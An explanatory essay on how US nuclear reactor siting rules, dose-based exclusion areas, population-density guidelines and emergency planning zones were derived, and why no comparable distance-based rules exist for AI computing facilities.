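# Why reactor siting rules and emergency planning zones have no counterpart for AI compute facilities

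## What a reactor license controls, and what a compute license might

In the United States, reactor siting rules determine where a nuclear power plant may be built, keeping it a set distance from people. They work together with emergency planning zones, the areas within a set distance of a plant for which officials plan evacuation and other protective actions before any accident. Distance-based rules suit reactors because radioactive material spreads out as the wind carries it away from a damaged plant, so people farther away usually receive a smaller dose of radiation.

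The large computing facilities that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) have no siting rules or emergency planning zones like those for reactors. No rule requires a company to build an AI data center a minimum distance from a city because of the models inside, and no county rehearses evacuating the area around one. Researchers often compare the dangers of advanced AI with those of nuclear technology, and some look to nuclear regulators as a model. Whether the lack of similar rules for AI is an oversight or makes sense depends on what each part of a reactor license is for.

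### The parts of a reactor license

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power and most civilian uses of radioactive material, including those in hospitals. In a July 2026 press release, the agency says it issues licenses, conducts inspections, enforces regulations and plans for incidents (NRC, 2026). Its rules are in title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). A company can apply under Part 50 for a construction permit and later for an operating license, or under the newer Part 52 for a single combined license that covers both construction and operation.

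On either route, the NRC's reviewers make many separate findings on quite different subjects. A simple way to sort them is to ask which ones the NRC would have to make again if the company moved the whole plant fifty miles, with the same reactor, fuel and staff.

The findings about the design would mostly stand. Reviewers check whether the reactor can shut down, stay cool and contain its radioactive material when equipment fails, which depends largely on the machinery. Part 52 allows the NRC to certify a design before anyone has chosen a site. The certification assumes certain limits on ground and weather conditions, such as the strongest shaking the plant must survive, and a company that later picks a site has to show that the site falls within them.

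Findings about the operator would mostly stand too. They cover the company's finances, technical competence, quality assurance, and guards, as well as the people at the controls, each of whom holds a personal license under Part 55. The rules on nuclear material go further, because they apply wherever the uranium is. A company needs permission to possess enriched fuel and must account for it, protect it, and ship it in approved packages, so some of these duties apply on a highway as well as inside the plant.

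The site findings are the ones the NRC would have to make from scratch. Most of them come under the NRC's *Part 100—Reactor Site Criteria*, which dates from April 1962. They cover hazards to the reactor, such as earthquakes, floods, an upstream dam, or a nearby airport or chemical works, as well as the danger the reactor poses to people around it. To limit that danger, an applicant establishes an exclusion area, where the license holder controls all activities and can remove people. The low population zone immediately surrounds the exclusion area and has few enough residents that officials could protect them in a serious accident. The population center distance is the distance from the reactor to the nearest edge of a densely populated center with more than about 25,000 residents.

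Emergency planning belongs with the site findings, although its main rules are in Part 50. Before a large reactor may operate, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that officials can and will protect the public in a radiological emergency. A plan that meets this standard names particular roads, schools and shelters, so it cannot be reused for a site fifty miles away.

A reactor's location matters even when nobody lives nearby, because the reactor still has to withstand the local earthquakes. Only the exclusion area, the two population criteria and the emergency planning zone depend on how far people live from the plant. They also depend on the reactor's design, since a reactor that would release less radioactive material in an accident can justify shorter distances.

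Siting and emergency planning are a small share of what the NRC regulates. The agency's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, has seventeen headings in its summary of major provisions. Three concern a reactor's location: emergency preparedness, site criteria, and early site permits, through which the NRC approves a site before a company has chosen a reactor. The rest cover matters such as quality assurance, design changes during construction, decommissioning funds, fuel enrichment, and license renewal. Counting headings is a crude measure, since one of the seventeen only deletes a footnote. Still, someone who wants to license AI "like nuclear power" is asking mostly for rules about things other than siting.

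### Rem, TEDE and everyday doses

NRC rules state radiation dose in rem. For the public around a reactor, the relevant measure is the total effective dose equivalent (TEDE), which the NRC defines as the sum of the doses from external and internal exposure. In an accident, a person under a passing radioactive cloud receives radiation from the cloud and from material that settles on the ground, and also breathes some of the material in. Because inhaled material can stay in the body, the internal dose includes the radiation it will deliver over the following fifty years.

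The word "effective" refers to a set of correction factors that the NRC adopted in 1991. According to the agency's 2026 proposal on radiation protection, the factors convert the risk from any type of exposure into a dose to the entire body. The dose from radioactive iodine in the thyroid can then be added to the dose from gamma rays through the whole body.

For scale, the average American receives about 0.62 rem a year, half of it from natural background radiation, according to the NRC's *Doses in Our Daily Lives*. A chest x-ray gives about 0.01 rem and a full-body CT scan 1 rem. The NRC's *Personal Annual Radiation Dose Calculator* lists yearly limits of 5 rem for people who work with radioactive material and 0.1 rem for members of the public.

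The limits rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in direct proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. If every dose carries some risk, then no distance from a reactor brings the risk to zero. A boundary around a plant therefore marks where the government has judged the remaining dose tolerable, a judgment that can't be based on physics alone.

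### The rewrite of the rules since 2025

Many NRC rules are now changing. On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It gave the NRC nine months to propose a wholesale revision of its regulations and eighteen months, until November 23, 2026, to finish it. It also limited the review of any new reactor to eighteen months and told the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. AI is part of the motive, since the order lists it among the industries that nuclear energy could power. The NRC proposed to keep the model and the current dose limits but to drop the requirement that license holders keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", according to Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026). The NRC would still prefer sites in areas of low population density but would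 allow a reactor in a denser area if a comparison of societal risks and benefits justified it. The size of emergency planning zones would depend on each plant's design. In March 2026 officials said they were on target for the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, however, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 26, 2027 as the date for the final siting rule. The NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026. That rule lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The older siting distances remain in force for now.

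### What a compute license could attach to

An AI cluster is a set of specialized chips linked by a network fast enough for the chips to work on one problem together. A frontier cluster is large enough to train or run the most capable models, and it may fill one building or span several. Any job a cluster does is a workload, and the workloads that matter most here are training and inference.

Training produces a model, which is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The cluster runs examples through the function, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this process for weeks or months. The chips have to share results as they go, so developers want them close together or joined by very fast lines.

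Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. The weights stay fixed while the cluster applies them to new input, such as a user's question. One copy of a model needs only enough chips to hold the weights and do the arithmetic, and it can run far from where it was trained, so a company may serve its users from many buildings at once. Much of today's training also includes a good deal of inference, because the model attempts tasks and its weights are then adjusted to favor the attempts that score better.

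After training, a model's weights are a set of files. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a wallet-sized drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

A license for a frontier cluster could in principle attach to the building, the chips, the company, the workload or the weights. If a company moves its cluster fifty miles and reloads the same weights, the model behaves as it did before, and a user on another continent is unlikely to notice. But a change of workload can, within an afternoon, alter everything an AI regulator might care about, even if the cluster stays where it is.

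A reactor's hazard comes mainly from the radioactive material in its core, and the amount depends on the plant's power and how long the fuel has been in use. Reviewers can limit both in the license. They can also learn something from a compute cluster's size, because it limits what the cluster could train in a given time, but the same chips can simulate the weather and start training a frontier model on the same day.

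The United States has no federal license of this kind. A data center needs local approvals, and often air permits for its generators, as other industrial buildings do. Bills in Congress would regulate the most capable AI, but for now a company can start a frontier training run without a federal license.

### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Proposals to borrow from nuclear regulation for AI are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation, and sorts them into four problem areas.

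The first area is the early development of a powerful technology. Works in this group discuss physicists' attempts at secrecy in the 1930s and 1940s and the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The second is international security, where authors adapt ideas such as deterrence. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", is based on the idea that rival states could hold back from a bid for AI dominance if each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. The third is international institutions and agreements. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, although most authors who discuss it also stress its limits.

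Domestic safety regulation is the fourth area and the one that bears on reactor licenses. The literature is young and small, and Hatz cites seven works. They argue that developers should show in advance that risks stay below set thresholds, a principle of modern nuclear safety regulation. Several call for a single outside body with a clear mandate, modeled on the NRC or the Federal Aviation Administration. Others look at the reporting of accidents and near misses, and at nuclear liability law, which channels responsibility for an accident to the plant's operator and requires insurance or a government indemnity. Hatz finds this group of writers quite optimistic about borrowing from nuclear regulation. The lessons Hatz collects from them do not include siting rules or emergency planning zones, so the parts of nuclear regulation that a plant's neighbors would know best have had little attention.

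Hatz accepts the differences that critics see between AI and nuclear technology but argues that the comparison is still useful. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks far more than people did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Nuclear history still offers concepts, warnings and examples of bold proposals, none of which require the two technologies to be closely alike. On this view, even finding that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI teaches us something.

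Although AI is software and uranium is a metal, the software runs on chips in buildings that an inspector can visit. Several proposals in the review rely on this and treat advanced chips somewhat as nuclear treaties treat uranium. The same proposals are harder to apply to the release of trained weights, which, as Hatz also reports, has no direct nuclear parallel. Unlike a fuel rod, weights can be copied to a thousand places within a day, and controlling the original chips does not bring the copies back.

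A siting boundary, such as the edge of a reactor's exclusion area, requires a quantity that stands for harm, which for reactors is radiation dose in rem. That quantity has to fall in a known way with distance from the source, and the government has to set a limit on it. An AI regulator could perhaps find a substitute for the rem, and could certainly pick a limit. But if the harm from a compute cluster does not weaken on its way to the people it reaches, there is no right distance at which to draw the boundary, however dangerous the cluster may be.

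## How a dose limit becomes a boundary around a reactor

To set the boundary of an exclusion area, an applicant assumes a severe accident and calculates the dose to a person downwind. Some radioactive material escapes from the fuel, a little of it leaks out of the building, and the wind carries and dilutes it before the person breathes it in. The dose falls with distance, and the exclusion area must extend at least to the point where the dose equals the legal limit. The same calculation with a longer exposure gives the outer edge of the low population zone.

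### The limits

The original test is still in force for older reactors and appears in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rule, under *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*. It limits a person's dose at two boundaries to 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid from radioactive iodine. At the exclusion area boundary, the limits apply to a person who stands at any point for the two hours immediately after the release begins. At the outer boundary of the low population zone, they apply to a person who stays at any point while the entire radioactive cloud passes. The thyroid has its own limit because it collects iodine, so most of the dose from breathing iodine goes to that small gland.

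Power reactors whose owners applied on or after January 10, 1997 fall under newer criteria, which keep both boundaries and limit the dose at each to 25 rem total effective dose equivalent (TEDE). TEDE includes the thyroid's contribution, so there is no separate thyroid limit. For the exclusion area, the applicant must calculate the dose over the worst two hours of the accident instead of the first two.

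The two exposure times make sense given where people live. Someone just outside the exclusion area is in the low population zone, where officials should be able to move people or get them indoors, and two hours is a rough allowance for doing that. Beyond the zone's outer edge, the siting rule doesn't assume that anyone will move, so the hypothetical person stays there for the whole release.

*Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), issued by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors before the NRC existed, allows a highway, railroad or waterway to cross an exclusion area if the license holder has arranged to control the traffic in an emergency. People should not normally live in the exclusion area, and anyone who does must be "subject to ready removal". The criteria set no maximum number of residents for the low population zone. Whether a given number of people could get out in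 time depends on the size and number of the highways, on advance planning, and on where in the zone the people live, so the answer can differ between two zones with the same radius and population.

A dose of 25 rem is about forty years' worth of the average American's exposure. The AEC took the figure from advice on radiation workers, in which an advisory body thought a once-in-a-lifetime accidental dose of that size could be left out of a worker's exposure record. In a footnote, the AEC said that neither 25 rem nor 300 rem was an acceptable emergency dose for the public. It called them "reference values" for judging sites against accidents of exceedingly low probability. An applicant who meets the limit has shown that a site is good enough for one hypothetical accident, which is easy to mistake for permission to expose the neighbors to 25 rem.

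### What escapes from the core and the building

The standard method dates from March 1962, when DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues worked through an example for the AEC in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*. Engineers call the document TID-14844, and a note in the siting rule still refers applicants to it as a point of departure.

The calculation began with a "maximum credible accident", one at least as bad as any other its authors considered believable. In this accident, a major pipe in a water-cooled reactor breaks completely, and the cooling water escapes and flashes into steam. The systems that should flood or spray the core fail to keep it cool. Even after the chain reaction stops, the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, and the fuel melts.

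The next step is the source term. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that all the noble gases in the core (mainly krypton and xenon), half the halogens (which include iodine) and 1 percent of the solids would escape into the reactor building. Together these make up about 15 percent of the core's radioactivity. They then assumed half the escaped iodine would stick to walls and equipment, leaving a quarter of the core's iodine in the building's air.

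Iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, accounts for more of the thyroid dose than any other isotope. The amount in the core depends almost entirely on the reactor's power. Producing one megawatt of heat takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ fissions a second, and about 2.9 percent of them lead to an atom of iodine-131. After a few months of steady operation, the iodine decays as fast as the reactor makes it, so the core holds a constant 25,100 curies per megawatt of heat. (A curie is 37 billion decays a second.) A quarter of that, about 6,300 curies per megawatt, ends up in the building's air.

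The building is a containment, a thick, nearly airtight shell around the reactor. DiNunno and colleagues assumed that it would leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day until the iodine had decayed away. Over two hours, that is one part in 12,000, or about 0.52 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt of heat. A reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat, and about a third as much electricity, would release 780 curies in two hours. Over the whole leak, the total is 72 curies per megawatt, nearly 140 times the two-hour release. This is the main reason the low population zone extends so much farther than the exclusion area.

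If a site has several reactors and an accident in one would not start an accident in another, the applicant calculates the distances for each reactor separately and overlays the results. If the reactors are connected closely enough for an accident to spread, the applicant assumes that they all release their material at once, unless there is a good argument for assuming less.

### How the air dilutes the release

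Outside the building, the material forms a plume that drifts downwind and spreads as it goes. For a release at ground level, and a person standing directly under the middle of the plume, the usual formula is:

χ/Q = 1 / (π σy σz u)

Here χ (chi) is the concentration in the air where the person is standing, in curies per cubic meter. Q is the release rate, in curies per second, and u is the wind speed, in meters per second. The plume's spread at that distance is σy (sigma-y) from side to side and σz up and down, both in meters. These are standard deviations, because the model assumes that the concentration follows a bell curve in each direction, highest in the middle. The π comes from the mathematics of the bell curves and from doubling the result, on the assumption that the ground reflects the part of the plume that would otherwise have spread below it.

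Dividing the concentration χ by the release Q gives a measure of how much the weather dilutes a release of any size. An applicant can multiply this ratio by whatever release a particular design might produce. A stronger wind spreads the same release through more air, so doubling the wind speed u halves the concentration.

DiNunno and colleagues chose weather that dilutes a plume slowly, with stable air and a wind of 1 meter per second, which is slower than a walking pace. Air is stable, with little vertical mixing, when a cool layer lies beneath a warmer one, as on many clear, calm nights. Meteorologists call these conditions class F, on a scale that starts at A for the most turbulent air. DiNunno and colleagues expected such weather between 15 and 25 percent of the time in most parts of the United States.

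In this version of the formula, both spreads grow with distance raised to the power 0.75. At 800 meters, the plume spreads about 43 meters sideways and 7 meters vertically. Putting these values into the formula with u = 1 gives χ/Q of about 0.001 seconds per cubic meter. At 16 kilometers, the spreads are about 400 and 70 meters, and χ/Q is about 0.000011. Increasing the distance 20 times therefore lowers the concentration by a factor of about 89.

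That figure is probably somewhat too high. DiNunno and colleagues compared their formula with a newer method that drew on field trials. The two agreed out to about seven miles, but beyond that the newer method gave somewhat higher concentrations. Modelers now often use a set of curves by the meteorologist Gary Briggs. For class F air over open country, these give spreads of about 31 and 10 meters at 800 meters, and about 397 and 44 meters at 16 kilometers. The concentration at 800 meters is almost the same as before, but the concentration at 16 kilometers is only about 55 times lower than at 800 meters, because stable air keeps holding the plume down. At long range, the difference moves a boundary by some miles. On either set of figures, someone ten miles away breathes a small fraction of what someone half a mile away does.

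### From a breath of air to a distance

To calculate the dose, DiNunno and colleagues assumed that an active adult breathes 10 cubic meters of air in an eight-hour working day, or about 0.00035 cubic meters a second. The amount of iodine a person inhales is the total release multiplied by χ/Q and this breathing rate.

For the 1,500-megawatt reactor, a person 1 kilometer away would inhale about 0.0002 curies of iodine-131 in two hours. Each curie inhaled delivers about 1.5 million rem to the thyroid, so the dose is around 290 rem. Four other isotopes of iodine bring the total to about 520 rem. The limit is 300 rem, so the boundary has to be more than 1 kilometer from the reactor.

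How much farther follows from the plume. In this version of the formula, concentration falls with distance to the power 1.5. The dose has to fall by a factor of about 1.7, which takes 1.45 times the distance, so it reaches 300 rem at about 1.45 kilometers, or 0.9 miles. DiNunno and colleagues list 0.88 miles for a reactor of this power. For the outer edge of the low population zone, where the person breathes the air for the whole event, they list 13.3 miles. Their results for a range of reactors were:

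| Reactor power (megawatts of heat) | Exclusion area distance (miles) | Low population zone distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.88 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 10.3 |
| 600 | 0.48 | 7.2 |
| 300 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

Doubling the power doubles the iodine, but it lengthens the exclusion distance by only about 60 percent. An internal memorandum from the drafting of the rule, the U.S. Government's *Proposed Part 100, Appendix "A", Last Table* (1961), gives the distance in miles as 0.00535 × P^(2/3), where P is the power in thermal megawatts. For 1,500 megawatts, the distance is 0.70 miles, a little less than the figure the AEC published a year later.

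According to the memorandum, the formula does not work below 300 megawatts. People near a reactor also receive gamma rays directly from the material inside the building. This radiation weakens with the square of the distance, and the air absorbs some of it. DiNunno and colleagues calculated both the thyroid dose and the whole-body dose, and used whichever required the longer distance. At 300 megawatts and above, the thyroid dose from iodine sets the exclusion distance. For smaller reactors, the 25 rem whole-body limit sets it, which is why the distances in the table shrink so slowly toward the bottom.

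### How far to trust the distances

DiNunno and colleagues described their results as approximations, "sometimes relatively poor ones", that probably erred toward longer distances. They estimated the size of the error for most of their assumptions. A real containment would leak more slowly as the steam inside condensed and the pressure dropped, so assuming a constant leak rate might overstate doses by a factor of 5 to 10. Shifts in the wind over several days could lower the dose to any one person by a factor of 2 to 50. In the weather that most sites have about three-quarters of the time, the air would dilute the plume 5 to 1,000 times more than they assumed. Water sprays and filters, which the example did not count, could remove enough iodine to cut the dose by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

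They also listed ways in which an accident could be worse. The total release into the building could in theory be up to six times larger than they assumed, and the release of long-lived material up to 99 times larger. The air at some sites is occasionally stiller than they assumed. If the containment failed at the outset, the consequences would increase by "many orders of magnitude".

The last of these matters far more than the rest. The calculation assumes that only one part in 12,000 of the containment building's contents leaks out in the first two hours, so an open containment could release thousands of times more. At the rate concentration falls with distance in this model, the boundary would have to be a hundred times farther away to offset even a thousandfold increase. The exclusion area and low population zone are thus sized for an accident in which the fuel melts but the containment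 holds. If the containment fails, people depend on other protections, including the separate rule on distance from population centers and the emergency plans.

The method is also somewhat circular. DiNunno and colleagues checked it against fifteen authorized or proposed reactors. The calculated and actual exclusion distances were both 0.50 miles for the Dresden plant in Illinois. Consolidated Edison's reactor in New York had only 0.30 miles, although the calculated distance was 0.48, and three others also fell short. The rest had at least the calculated distance. DiNunno and colleagues offered the comparison as a sign that their distances reflected current practice, and the AEC recommended the method partly for that reason.

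So the physics did not produce the distances on its own. The AEC had a sense of how far from people a reactor ought to be, and its staff found a reasonable set of assumptions that gave roughly those answers. I don't think

 that makes the method worthless. It gave regulators a consistent way to compare a large reactor with a small one, or a tight building with a leaky one, which a general sense of prudence could not. But its precision is greater than its accuracy, and a boundary at 0.88 miles could as reasonably have been at half a mile or at two.

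### Trading distance for containment

An older rule of thumb relied almost entirely on distance. Histories of reactor safety usually trace it to a 1950 report by the AEC's Reactor Safeguard Committee. The rule set the radius of the exclusion area in miles at R = 0.01√P, where P is the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3 million kilowatts, so the radius would be about 17 miles and the owner would have to control more than 900 square miles of land.

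The 1950 formula depends only on the reactor's power, so putting the reactor inside a strong, airtight building would not have reduced the land a company needed. Extending the 1962 method to the same 3,000-megawatt reactor gives an exclusion distance of about 1.4 miles. Most of the difference comes from the later method's assumption that the containment will work.

In February 1961 the AEC published draft siting guides with a worked example in an appendix, and many commenters objected to the example. They thought that a single set of numbers would make the guides inflexible, and that the example put too much emphasis on isolation and left little chance for engineered safeguards to eventually replace isolation. The AEC took the example out of the rule and issued it separately as TID-14844. It kept its policy of placing reactors away from dense populations, but encouraged applicants to show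 that other considerations mattered at their sites.

The final rule explicitly allowed the AEC to accept a site with unfavorable physical characteristics if the reactor's design included adequate "compensating engineering safeguards". For a reactor of a new and unproven type, the AEC wanted additional protection, from either isolation or engineering. It admitted that it did not yet know how to weigh isolation against engineering, and expected experience at operating plants to help.

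The dose calculation shows how much safety equipment can reduce the required distance. When iodine sets the distance, a filter or spray system that removes 90 percent of it allows a boundary about 4.6 times closer. For a 3,000-megawatt reactor, the 1962 method would put the outer edge of the low population zone about 21 miles away without such a system, but the edge could be about 4.5 miles away with one. Filters can't shrink the exclusion area indefinitely, because they don't block the gamma rays coming through the walls, though thicker walls would help.

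A utility has reasons to prefer the filter, because land is expensive and a plant close to its customers needs shorter power lines. But distance protects the public without electricity or maintenance, while a spray system works only if its pumps start during an accident. Much of the rest of a reactor license, including the requirements for testing, quality assurance and backup power, is there to ensure that such equipment works when needed. Those requirements became more important as the exclusion area got smaller.

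### The proposal for two tiers

The NRC now also proposes to use the 25 rem figure to divide power reactors into two tiers, according to the harm they could do if nothing contained their radioactive material. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the July 2026 proposal as a 553-page rulemaking.

A power reactor is Tier 1 if its applicant shows an "unmitigated consequence" of less than 25 rem TEDE at the exclusion area boundary. Every other power reactor is Tier 2, including any whose unmitigated dose is unknown. The Tier 1 test is much harder to pass than the 1962 test, which gives full credit for a containment that leaks 0.1 percent a day. A large conventional reactor would almost certainly fail the Tier 1 test. The likely candidates for Tier 1 are small reactors with little radioactive material, or designs whose fuel retains it even when other equipment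 fails.

Tier 1 would allow a lighter investigation of the site. Today all new power reactors must meet criteria the NRC wrote mainly for large water-cooled plants. Applicants must document details such as maximum wind speeds, the materials under the foundations, how often earthquakes recur and how fast groundwater moves, and the fieldwork can be slow and expensive. Tier 1 applicants would instead use the less detailed criteria that now apply to testing reactors, and could scale the investigation to the risk. Tier 2 applicants would still have to meet the fuller requirements.

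The NRC ignores the safety systems when deciding how closely to study the ground because an earthquake or flood can disable all of them at once. An applicant who counts on those systems to keep the dose low is assuming that they would still work afterward. If the dose would stay below 25 rem even without them, a mistake about the local geology would do much less harm.

The exclusion area and low population zone would remain in both tiers. For Tier 1, the NRC would replace the old whole-body and thyroid limits with the 25 rem TEDE limit that already applies to newer reactors. It would also rewrite the footnote about a melted core so that applicants with unusual designs could calculate a release from the physics of their own fuel and barriers. Some of these designs have no conventional containment building and rely instead on several barriers, such as coatings on the fuel.

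None of this is final yet. By late October 2026, the NRC had completed only one major reactor rule under the executive order, the one on test data, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026). The NRC had also put many details of the unmitigated calculation into draft guidance, and how many designs qualify will depend on those details. Because the test applies at the exclusion area boundary, a company whose reactor narrowly fails could still pass by buying a wider strip of land around it.

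## Why reactors are kept away from cities

The dose limits at the edge of the exclusion area and the low population zone are set for one hypothetical person, so they are the same whether a thousand people or a million live farther out. Other siting rules account for population. The regulations set a minimum distance to the nearest sizable town and favor thinly populated areas, and NRC guidance adds a figure for population density.

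### The distance to the nearest population center

For newer reactors, eCFR's *Non-seismic siting criteria* requires the population center distance to be at least one and one-third times the radius of the low population zone. The edge of the population center depends on where people live, not on political boundaries. It can be the first streets of an unincorporated suburb of 30,000, but not a city limit that runs through empty fields.

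When the AEC adopted the rule in 1962, it said it wanted to limit the total dose to large numbers of people. It also wanted to give cities some protection in an accident worse than the one in the dose calculation, since evacuating a whole city might not be feasible. The AEC chose the figure, as it had the dose calculation, partly because it fitted several projects already under review.

Adding a third to the distance reduces the dose only modestly. In the 1962 plume formula, dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power 1.5. If a person at the outer edge of the low population zone would receive 25 rem, someone a third farther away would receive about 16 rem. That is a high dose for the edge of a big city, so the version of the rule for older reactors adds that very large cities may need a greater distance because of the total dose to the population. The version for newer reactors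 drops that sentence and relies on the general preference for low-density areas.

The rule was tested within months, when Consolidated Edison applied in December 1962 to build a plant of about 1,000 megawatts of electricity at Ravenswood in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. The site was inside New York City, so its distance from the nearest population center was zero. A plant that size needs roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat. Without filters or sprays, the 1962 method would give it a low population zone extending about 21 miles and require the nearest population center to be at least 28 miles away. With equipment that removed 90 percent of the iodine, the required distance would still be about 6 miles.

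Consolidated Edison argued in effect that a strong enough containment could replace distance altogether. The AEC treated its distances as guides, so it could have agreed, but its regulatory staff had serious doubts and many residents opposed the plant. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, said publicly that he would not want to live in Queens if the company built it. Consolidated Edison withdrew the application in January 1964, saying it could buy hydroelectric power from Canada instead.

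The AEC never formally ruled on Ravenswood, so the case is weaker evidence of the rule's force than a refusal would have been. But the rule required the company to justify an exception, and it did not manage to do so. The company built its next reactors at Indian Point, about 25 miles north of the city line, where it already had one. Later in the 1960s, doubts at the AEC also led a New Jersey utility to give up a site at Burlington, between Philadelphia and Trenton, and build farther down the Delaware River.

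### Five hundred people per square mile

The preference for low population density in paragraph (h) of the current rule is looser than the distance requirement. Reactors should be away from "very densely populated centers", and areas of low density are "generally" preferred. A site away from such centers but not in a low-density area may still be acceptable for safety, environmental, economic or other reasons.

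NRC's Regulatory Guide 4.7, *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations*, recommends a population density of at most 500 people per square mile, averaged over any radial distance out to 20 miles. Because the average has to hold at every distance, empty land 15 miles out can't make up for a crowded town 3 miles out. Part-time residents, workers and visitors count in proportion to the time they spend in the area. NRC still listed Revision 4 (2024) as the latest version in August 2026.

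Suppose a company wants to build a large reactor. Its dose calculations give an exclusion area of half a mile and a low population zone of 3 miles, so the nearest population center must be at least 4 miles away. A town of 18,000 begins at 3.5 miles, but it is too small to count as a population center. A city of 60,000 has its legal limit at 3.8 miles, but the land just inside the limit is farmland and the houses begin at 5 miles, so the site passes.

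The company then counts everyone within a series of circles around the reactor:

| Distance from reactor (miles) | People within that distance | Area (square miles) | People per square mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22,000 | 79 | 280 |
| 8 | 91,000 | 201 | 453 |
| 10 | 98,000 | 314 | 312 |
| 20 | 680,000 | 1,257 | 541 |

The small city raises the density at 8 miles, and the suburbs of a bigger one raise it to 541 at 20 miles, above the guideline of 500. The guide advises against a site when the density is "well in excess" of the guideline, which 541 probably is not. The company would still have to look closely at alternative sites with fewer people nearby. It could prefer this one if, for example, the ground were less prone to earthquakes or the plant needed shorter power lines.

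Better filters would help with only one of the tests. If they cut the low population zone to 1.5 miles, the required distance to a population center would fall from 4 miles to 2, but the densities in the table would stay the same. The 20-mile distance for large reactors is also the same for every design. The density guideline therefore offers some protection even if the containment fails, an accident the dose calculation leaves out.

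The guideline applies only when a company chooses a site. It covers the population at initial approval and for about five years afterward. Later growth should lead to changes in the emergency plan, but under the guide it is not a factor in license renewal or, by itself, a reason to restrict an operating plant. A city may therefore grow closer to an existing reactor than the guideline would recommend for a new one. The guide also does not bind applicants, who may justify another method.

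### An alternative for small reactors

Revision 4 added an alternative to the 20-mile distance for small modular reactors and designs that do not use ordinary water as coolant. The applicant calculates how far from the plant a person could receive 1 rem TEDE in the 30 days after a release, then doubles that distance. The limit of 500 people per square mile applies only within that radius. If the dose reaches 1 rem at 2 miles, the applicant checks the density out to 4 miles instead of 20.

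The 1 rem limit is much stricter than the 25 rem limit at the older boundaries, and the calculation covers more than the standard accident. For small water-cooled reactors, it includes severe accidents that threaten the containment. By the old plume formula, the dose at twice the 1 rem distance would be about a third of a rem, or half the average American's yearly dose.

If nobody beyond the site boundary would receive 1 rem, population density might not limit the choice of site. The rule on population centers would still apply, but it covers only centers of more than about 25,000 people. According to the guide, such a reactor could stand inside a town of up to roughly that size, provided the company can support its estimate of the radioactive material that would escape.

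### Harm beyond the siting distances

Population dose is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, in person-rem. A thousand people who receive 10 rem each have a population dose of 10,000 person-rem, and so do a million people who receive 0.01 rem each. If cancer risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses, as the linear no-threshold model assumes, both groups would have the same expected number of extra cancers. The NRC has long estimated about one fatal cancer per 2,000 person-rem, or about five deaths in either group.

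A plume widens as it drifts downwind, so each person in it breathes less radioactive material, but it also covers more people. Where people are spread evenly, a plume twice as wide gives half the dose to twice as many people, so the total dose stays the same.

Spreading upward reduces the population dose because it carries material above the people on the ground. But air near the ground often mixes only up to a certain height, commonly around a kilometer during the day. Once the plume fills that layer, it can't spread any further upward, so each mile of travel adds almost as many person-rem as the mile before.

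The total stays finite because the plume gradually loses material. If the plume fills a layer of air 1,000 meters deep, the wind blows at 5 meters per second, and particles settle onto the ground at an effective speed of 1 centimeter per second, the plume loses about 0.2 percent of its particles per kilometer, so half are still in the air after 215 miles. In this simple model, people more than 215 miles from the reactor receive half the population dose from breathing the plume, and people within 20 miles receive only about 6 percent.

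The 6 percent figure is too low, because the plume is shallower and more concentrated near the reactor. Briggs's curves for air of average stability raise the share to perhaps a quarter. Rain, radioactive decay and real settlement patterns would also change it, and a low-density site would lower it. The rules on population out to 20 miles may still not affect most of the population dose.

Siting rules still protect many people, because only those fairly close to a plant could receive enough radiation to become ill within days. The guide also cites easier emergency planning and less property damage as reasons to keep reactors away from dense centers. But even for reactors, distance can't remove the harm that consists of very small risks to very many people, a limit that matters to anyone who wants to copy siting rules for another technology.

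### The dispute over small doses

How much harm occurs far from a reactor depends on whether small doses cause cancer in proportion to their size, and nobody has been able to settle that by counting cases. In the example of a million people who receive 0.01 rem each, cancer from other causes will eventually kill around 180,000, so no study could detect the five additional deaths expected if harm is proportional to dose.

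Supporters of the linear model point out that cancer rates among atomic bomb survivors rise roughly in line with dose, and that a single particle of radiation can damage DNA. Studies of nuclear workers extend the evidence to lower doses. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers in France, the United Kingdom, and the United States (INWORKS)* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) followed about 310,000 workers, whose doses built up over years and averaged around 2 rem. Deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, and the study found no sign that the effect per unit of dose was weaker at low doses.

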